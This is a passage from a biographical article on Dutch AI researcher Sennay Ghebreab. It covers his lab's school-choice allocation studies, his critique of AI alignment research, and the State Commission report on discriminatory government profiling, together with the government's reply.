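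Mayesha Tasnim, a PhD student at the Informatics Institute, studied an alternative to the lottery with Ghebreab and others. It assigns all pupils at once so that, on average, they get schools as high on their lists as possible. In simulations, it roughly matched or outperformed the lottery in 14 of 16 scenarios, even when some families ranked schools strategically. But Tasnim also found a simple way to exploit it. A family can list its real favourite first, followed by very popular schools it does not want. Because those schools are likely to be full, the method is more likely to give the child the favourite. Families need to know only which schools are popular, and those with better information could gain at the expense of others.

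The existing system does not fully prevent this either. In 2019, after complaints and legal appeals, Amsterdam added a placement guarantee for pupils who did not get into any of their preferred schools. Tasnim's thesis, *One-sided matching under strategic reporting* (2026), shows that the guarantee gives families a reason to change their lists. If many do so, the city may be unable to honour the guarantee. School boards had responded to the strategic behaviour by withholding some information, including the lottery numbers that had been good enough for each school.

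In *Modeling Strategic Risk in School Choice* (2025), Tasnim, Verhagen and colleagues, including Ghebreab, tested whether secrecy was the right response. They asked 140 Amsterdam parents to choose between an honest list, a mildly strategic one and an aggressive one that carried a greater risk of getting no place. Parents chose first without knowing the chances of success, then with realistic chances that made strategy look risky. Finally, they saw chances that made the aggressive list look very attractive, with a 90% probability of getting the first choice.

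Parents chose the honest list most often every time, and those who were strategic mostly chose the mild version. But more parents were strategic when they knew the chances. The thesis concludes that information about the risks can deter manipulation, which is a stronger claim than this result supports. Tasnim and colleagues presented the situations to everyone in the same order, so practice may have affected the answers. More than half of the parents had a master's degree or a doctorate, so the findings may not hold for parents in general.

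The thesis does not recommend one replacement for the lottery. Tasnim found that AI methods that learn from examples can sometimes give better matches than established methods while being harder to exploit. According to the University of Amsterdam's *How can algorithms allocate school places fairly* (2026), she wants policymakers to test any change more broadly before introducing it.

### The lab since 2024

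In October 2024, near the end of its first four years, the lab shared its lessons with aldermen from Amsterdam and Rotterdam and a representative of Curaçao's regulatory authority. The University of Amsterdam mentioned plans for a "Civic AI Lab 2.0" but did not say what the lessons were. A month earlier, the university and the city of Amsterdam had signed a letter of intent for another partnership, the Urban Impact Lab, which includes the Civic AI Lab. The partnership is due to run for at least four years and work on health, civic participation and urban development, according to the university's *Urban Impact Lab*.

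The lab has also put more emphasis on involving residents. At a public event in January 2025, Paul Verhagen, its strategic liaison, distinguished between AI "for", "with" and "by" people. AI "for" people can still mean that officials decide what is good for everyone. AI "with" people involves them in the design, and AI "by" people raises the question of who owns the technology. Verhagen (2025) said that researchers were talking to parents in the Southeast district about how the school choice algorithm felt to them and whether they found it humane, and wanted to know whether parents in other districts, such as the South, felt the same way.

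This approach is central to URRRRRban, a project on urban policymaking whose consortium received €3.1 million from the Dutch Research Council. The lab's share is not public. Mascha van der Voort of the University of Twente leads the project, and Ghebreab is a co-applicant. In December 2025, the University of Amsterdam announced that Ghebreab, his colleague Aida Kalender and the lab would lead the work on developing AI with communities that have little trust in government. The project will last six years, according to LAB42, the university building and community where the lab is based.

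Ghebreab still leads the lab, and in 2026 ICAI listed the same four partners as at the opening. The original budget covered four years, and the partners do not seem to have published a new one, so it is less clear how much each now pays.

### Influence on policy and outside criticism

There is no public evidence so far that the lab's findings have changed a government decision. The university wrote in 2024 that the lab had had a significant impact on society, but gave no example. School admissions would be the most likely place to find such a change, but Amsterdam was still using the lottery in September 2026. Policymakers and the senior academics who advised them had mostly considered it too risky to try a system that families could exploit.

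Academic reviewers criticised the first school choice study for being too specific to Amsterdam and not novel enough. The researchers replied that local problems can reveal weaknesses in a general theory. The lottery, for example, came from a well-regarded method that worked less well once schools could no longer rank their applicants.

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair algorithm for detecting welfare fraud has attracted much more criticism. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes it as a five-year experiment in responsible AI. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city revised the algorithm after tests showed bias, then dropped the system after a pilot still showed some bias, including against women. The Digital Speaker's blog post *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* lists the Civic AI Lab among the outside experts the city involved. That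 is weak evidence for holding the lab responsible, especially without details of what it advised. The lab does not appear to have responded publicly.

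## Professorship and public roles since 2023

Ghebreab became full professor of Socially Intelligent AI on 1 March 2023, according to the entry *prof. dr. S. Ghebreab* in the University of Amsterdam's online register. Some earlier press items called him professor when he was still an associate professor. The chair is in the Faculty of Science. When the university announced the appointment, it described the chair's central problem as how AI can learn and promote human values when people and communities differ in what they value.

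### The SIAS group and CommuniCity

He leads the Socially Intelligent Artificial Systems (SIAS) group at the Informatics Institute. In December 2023 the group had three research lines, named after the sectors involved. Fernando Santos, a co-author of the metro study, led the public-public line, Giovanni Sileno the public-civic line, and Erman Acar the public-private line.

Besides the Civic AI Lab, the group works on explaining automated decisions in finance. It also works on social media algorithms that recommend new contacts, with the aim of improving how people behave towards one another in the long term. In Heritage4Future, it works with Afro-Caribbean communities in the Netherlands to add untold stories to archives, so that AI models and policymakers have more representative material.

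CommuniCity, a project funded by the European Union, brings technology companies, public services and marginalised groups together to develop technology. Ghebreab told the University of Amsterdam around 2024 that the hardest part was finding "ambassadors" from these communities, earning their trust and keeping them involved as full partners. He had seen many projects in Amsterdam try to close a gap between residents and institutions without understanding which groups felt excluded, and he thought this could damage trust. A weakness of working through ambassadors is that one person may not speak for a whole community.

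### AI as a mirror

Ghebreab gave his inaugural lecture on 15 December 2023. He built it on a comparison between AI and mirrors, drawing on a history of the mirror by Sabine Melchior-Bonnet. The lecture announces five functions of mirrors but names four:

- Reflection shows people what they look like.
- Introspection is the examination of one's own feelings, motives and actions.
- Imagination lets people picture themselves or society differently. Around 1650 the Jesuit Athanasius Kircher developed a machine that showed viewers an animal's head in place of their own.
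- Transformation is actual change. In the Renaissance, less privileged people used mirrors to make themselves look more like the wealthy.

Ghebreab argued that AI can do the same for a whole society, because it learns from data about what large numbers of people think and do. He cited the comedian Bassem Youssef, who had asked ChatGPT whether Israelis deserve to be free and whether Palestinians do. ChatGPT answered "Yes" to the first question and "It is complex" to the second. Ghebreab took these answers to reflect the world's dominant views. Two answers are weak evidence for that, because a chatbot's answers also depend on the wording of the question and on how its developers trained it to handle sensitive subjects.

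Ghebreab then compared the public sector, especially universities, and the private sector, especially large technology companies, to two parallel mirrors. Such mirrors produce an endless row of ever smaller copies of the same object. If only these two sectors build AI, he said, it will keep repeating the same opinions and behaviour.

Ghebreab compares the civic sector, meaning citizens, communities and their organisations, to the third mirror in a kaleidoscope, which makes new patterns together with the other two. He wants citizens and these groups to help design, develop, use and improve AI. The comparison explains why he values participation, but it does not establish that a third party will produce more varied results. That depends on which citizens take part and whether they can overrule the other two sectors.

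### What Ghebreab takes from Paulo Freire

Ghebreab takes his account of how societies repeat themselves from the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, who wrote *Pedagogy of the Oppressed*. In this account, people learn assumptions and roles from their families and schools, and the law, the media and other institutions then reinforce them. Ghebreab calls this a cycle of oppression and thinks AI has become part of it, because people develop AI in the same institutions and train it on data that contain the same assumptions.

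Freire also criticised "banking education", in which teachers deposit knowledge in passive students, and "false generosity", which relieves suffering but leaves its causes in place. As a way out, he wanted education to start from problems in people's own lives and to combine reflection with action. Ghebreab connected these ideas to a cycle of liberation, taking its stages from the educator Bobbie Harro. In this cycle, people first change how they see themselves, then build ties outside their own group, create new shared cultures and finally make the changes part of daily life.

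The mirror's four functions, reflection, introspection, imagination and transformation, repeat in this cycle. Ghebreab gave each a counterpart in AI research. Selecting better data improves reflection, and algorithms that find patterns help with introspection. Simulations, such as the group's work on public transport, support imagination. Transformation consists of putting the results into practice step by step.

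### His objection to AI safety research

Ghebreab described AI safety research as work on value alignment, the problem of making the goals and actions of machines fit human values. He objects that this research starts from existing society, and that people's present values include discrimination, polarisation and hate. Because a machine that fits those values will also act on them, he expects AI to do harm "despite and even because of" alignment.

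He wants people first to learn about their values and align them with one another. Alignment between people and machines would then follow as a "natural byproduct". This is the least convincing step, because a society could agree completely on its values and still build a system that does not follow them. Safety researchers also study whether an AI system does what its developers intend and whether it deceives them.

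Some alignment researchers share part of his criticism. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues reject the idea that AI should simply satisfy the preferences of its user, its developer or humanity as a whole. They propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role and negotiated by everyone with a stake in that role. A landlord might prefer a program that rejects applicants from a minority, for instance, but those applicants would have no reason to accept such a rule. On this view, alignment need not copy people's prejudices, and people can agree on rules for a machine while disagreeing about much else.

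This is a good answer to the claim that alignment must carry over discrimination, but it does not settle who gets to negotiate. Ghebreab could reply that governments and companies usually choose the participants, and that a negotiation between unequal parties may protect the existing order. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want AI systems that serve people whose values differ, while Ghebreab wants AI to help change the values and institutions themselves.

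He also criticized calls for an AI pause, the best known of which was an open letter of March 2023 that asked laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for six months. Ghebreab said such calls set humans against AI and distract from the social causes of harm, and he preferred calls for social reflection. A pause could, however, provide time for that reflection. In 2026 he helped call for a halt to one government practice, though not to AI development.

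### The State Commission and the harm from profiling

Ghebreab was one of the eight members of the State Commission against Discrimination and Racism (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme), which began its four-year term on 1 May 2022 with Joyce Sylvester as chair. The House of Representatives had asked for the commission, partly because of the childcare benefits scandal. Ghebreab and Linnet Taylor, a professor at Tilburg University, chaired the subcommittee on data-driven profiling, in which an agency uses data about groups to decide which individuals to check. Its report, *Principes voor profilering* ("Principles for profiling"), came out on 7 May 2026.

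In the childcare benefits scandal, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents and carers of fraud and pursued them for years. Many belonged to ethnic minorities or had low incomes. The authority used nationality, including dual nationality, in deciding whom to check intensively. It also treated people who received the most money as the greatest risk, which directed suspicion at poor families because the lowest earners were entitled to the highest benefits.

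The consequences were severe partly because the government had widened its definition of fraud in 2013. Its legal adviser, the Council of State, had recommended limiting the term to deliberate deceit, but the government also included culpable failures to provide information. People who had made a mistake could therefore face large repayments and fines. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

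The second case involved DUO, the agency that pays student grants. Students who live away from their parents receive more money, and DUO checked whether those who claimed it really lived away from home. It chose whom to check using a profile that, according to the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit, scored students on their type of education, their age and the distance to their parents' address. The profile did not include ethnicity, but students with a migration background fell into the high-scoring groups more often, so DUO checked them more often. This is indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage. DUO apologised in 2024.

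### The report's three tests

The State Commission asked whether profiling is compatible with a government that wants to prevent discrimination. It judged the practice by three principles of good public administration.

#### The rule of law

When the government uses a profile, it treats people differently before there is any concrete suspicion against them, so it needs an objective justification. The aim must be legitimate, and the profile must be suitable, necessary and proportionate. Dutch law forbids profiles that use race directly and sets very strict conditions for indirect distinctions, such as those based on postcodes in segregated cities.

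In practice, agencies largely judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions. The probation service used an algorithm called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to estimate the risk of reoffending. In February 2026 the justice inspectorate reported that OxRec contained software errors, used outdated figures and relied on data from a different population. It also used variables that could disadvantage people with a migration background. The service had received warnings about discrimination in 2020 but took no concrete measures until the inspectorate investigated. It then stopped using OxRec immediately.

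Profiling can also produce data that wrongly seems to confirm the profile. Suppose 5% of people break a rule in each of two equally large neighbourhoods. An agency that checks 800 people in one and 200 in the other will find about 40 violations in the first and 10 in the second. If it plans its next checks from these totals, it will wrongly conclude that the first neighbourhood is four times as risky.

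Researchers at Eindhoven University of Technology concluded that statistical measures of fairness alone are not enough to establish or remedy discrimination.

#### Democracy

The State Commission found that agencies often present profiling as a technical choice, although it is a political decision about how to treat citizens. People frequently do not know that an agency has profiled them, which makes it hard to object, and the affected groups have little say in the design.

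The government has a public register of algorithms, but agencies decide what to enter and how to classify it. As of 26 March 2026, they had classified only 38 of the 1,392 registered algorithms as high-risk. Many municipalities had not registered any.

#### The capacity to govern well

Agencies usually defend profiling as efficient, but often cannot show that it works better than the alternatives. DUO, for example, had not sufficiently examined other ways of checking students. Agencies also tend to count the violations they catch, although the purpose of enforcement is to get people to follow the rules. Profiling could even reduce compliance if people outside the profile expect fewer checks and take more risks.

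The report draws mainly on known scandals and on findings by regulators, researchers and human rights organisations. This is strong evidence that the failures recur in different agencies, but it does not show what share of all profiling systems discriminate. Ghebreab told the University of Amsterdam in May 2026 that the known cases were probably the tip of the iceberg, which is plausible but hard to check because the register is so incomplete.

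### A halt, and what could replace profiling

The State Commission called on the government to stop current and planned uses of data-driven profiling and to limit its spread. If the government wants to resume profiling, it should first show that a profile is necessary and proportionate and does not discriminate. A central regulator should also review profiling across agencies, because profiles that each seem acceptable may keep selecting the same people.

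The commission supported collecting data on inequality between groups, provided people consented to its use and helped shape the resulting policy. But it was sceptical even of profiling meant to help people, because agencies may later use the same data to punish them. The same objection would apply to the refugee placement algorithm that Ghebreab had praised.

As alternatives, the commission recommended random samples and, where possible, checks on everyone. Checking everyone removes the need for selection, but agencies consider it impossible for many large schemes. A random sample gives everyone the same chance of being checked, which is easy to explain and prevents an agency from singling out a group at the selection stage.

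In the May interview, Ghebreab said that scientific research showed random sampling to be at least as effective as profiling. The report makes the weaker claim that evidence for profiling's advantage is often missing. *To Catch a Terrorist* (2010) by the American scientist William Press, which the report cites, helps to show when Ghebreab's claim holds.

Press considered a search for one offender in which the same person can come up for checking again and again, as at an airport. If *p* is the probability that a particular person is the offender, and *q* is that person's chance of selection at each check, then

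average number of checks needed = p₁/q₁ + p₂/q₂ + … + pₙ/qₙ

With random selection, every *q* is 1/n and the total is n. If the authorities select people in proportion to their risk, each *q* equals *p*, every fraction is 1 and the total is again n. This is no better than random selection because the authorities keep rechecking the same innocent people. The best strategy is to select people in proportion to the square root of their risk.

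Suppose that ten people in a group of 100 together account for half the risk. Random selection and proportional profiling both need 100 checks on average, while the square-root method, a mild form of profiling, needs 80.

The comparison also changes if an agency remembers whom it has checked, as a benefits office can. Checking the ten high-risk people first and then everyone else takes 30.5 checks on average, compared with 50.5 in random order. Ghebreab's claim is therefore too general. But both calculations assume that the risk estimates are correct, which agencies have often failed to show. A random sample also helps test those estimates, because an agency that checks only people who fit its profile cannot know how many violations it is missing among everyone else.

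### The government's response

Within days, the campaign group Privacy First and a committee of human rights lawyers drew MPs' attention to the report in *Commissiedebat 21 mei 2026 inzake Discriminatie, racisme en mensenrechten* (Privacy First, 2026). On 10 June, the Socialist MP Sandra Beckerman asked the government in a motion to carry out the report's recommendations (Beckerman, 2026, *Motie van het lid Beckerman*).

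Interior minister Pieter Heerma replied that the government took the warnings extremely seriously and was already acting to reduce the risks. But he called the motion premature, according to the Tweede Kamer's record of the debate, *Discriminatie, racisme en mensenrechten*. Beckerman objected that her motion concerned the May report, which MPs had already discussed, not the commission's final report. Heerma said the government would answer both together.

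On 2 July he wrote in the Ministerie van BZK's *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2026) that he could not yet say when or in what form that answer would come. He also announced that the ministry is preparing a bill to extend the equal treatment law to government action, and expects to publish a draft for consultation in the first half of 2027. Currently, people can take complaints about discriminatory government decisions to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights only if the complaints concern race and social security or social protection.

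In another letter on 10 July, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, Heerma (2026) repeated that the response to the final report would include the reply on profiling. The tax authority and DUO do not appear to have publicly answered the call for a halt, although a tax authority employee was one of the experts who commented on a draft.

The final report, *Discriminatie doorbreken* ("Breaking through discrimination"), had appeared on 8 June. The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme (2026) concluded that the Netherlands violates the constitutional right to equal treatment in practice, and proposed ten actions on subjects including legislation, supervision and research. In the June debate, the independent MP Mona Keijzer accused the commission of making hurt feelings the standard for discrimination and of misreporting a court decision about her. The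 Ministerie van BZK's *Beslisnota bij Kamervragen lid Schilder over eindrapport Staatscommissie tegen discriminatie en racisme* (2026) confirms that the commission ceased to exist with this report. Ghebreab is therefore no longer a member.

### Positions in late 2026

Ghebreab's professorship and his role at the Civic AI Lab are the best documented of his current positions. The evidence for the others is older, and he may have left some of them since.

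| Position | Most recent dated evidence |
|---|---|
| Professor of Socially Intelligent AI, University of Amsterdam | May 2026 |
| Founder and scientific director, Civic AI Lab | May 2026 as founder; March 2023 as scientific director |
| Programme director, master's in Information Studies | Around 2024 |
| Head of the SIAS group | December 2023 |
| Supervisory board member, NEMO Science Museum | March 2023 |
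| Member of the Dutch National Police's ethics committee | March 2023 |
| Member of the Dutch Refugee Council's advisory committee on reception and integration | March 2023 |
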